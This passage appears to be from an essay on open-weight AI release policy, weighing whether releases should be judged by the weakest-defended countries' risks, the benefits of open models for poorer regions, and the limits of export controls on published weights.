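One view is that the release decision should be based on the defences of the least protected countries. They had no part in the decision, and some have no AI industry and little ability to test models. Some harms also cross borders. Someone who wants to make a pathogen can look for a supplier in a country that doesn't require screening, and a pandemic that starts there will reach countries that do. Özcan and colleagues call the risk inherently global for this reason and want national AI institutes to agree on common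 standards.

The argument against this is that any one country with weak defences could stop a release for everybody. Those countries may have the most to gain from open weights. Tse and colleagues point out that people can adapt an open model to languages that large companies neglect and run it where internet connections are unreliable. Local defenders can use it as well. A rule meant to protect poorer countries could leave them dependent on a few foreign companies that can cut off access.

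The better approach probably depends on the harm. If the figures exist, a developer can estimate fraud in each country and add up the results. For a pandemic, an average across countries is of little use, because one successful attack in the least protected country could start one.

A developer can't limit an open-weight release to countries with strong defences, because anyone can pass a copy across a border. Even a hosted model is hard to keep within one country. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12 to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for customers worldwide. Khawam thinks that export controls can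 still reduce the risks from open models if governments apply them at the right points, but that they can't give developers back control of weights they have already published.
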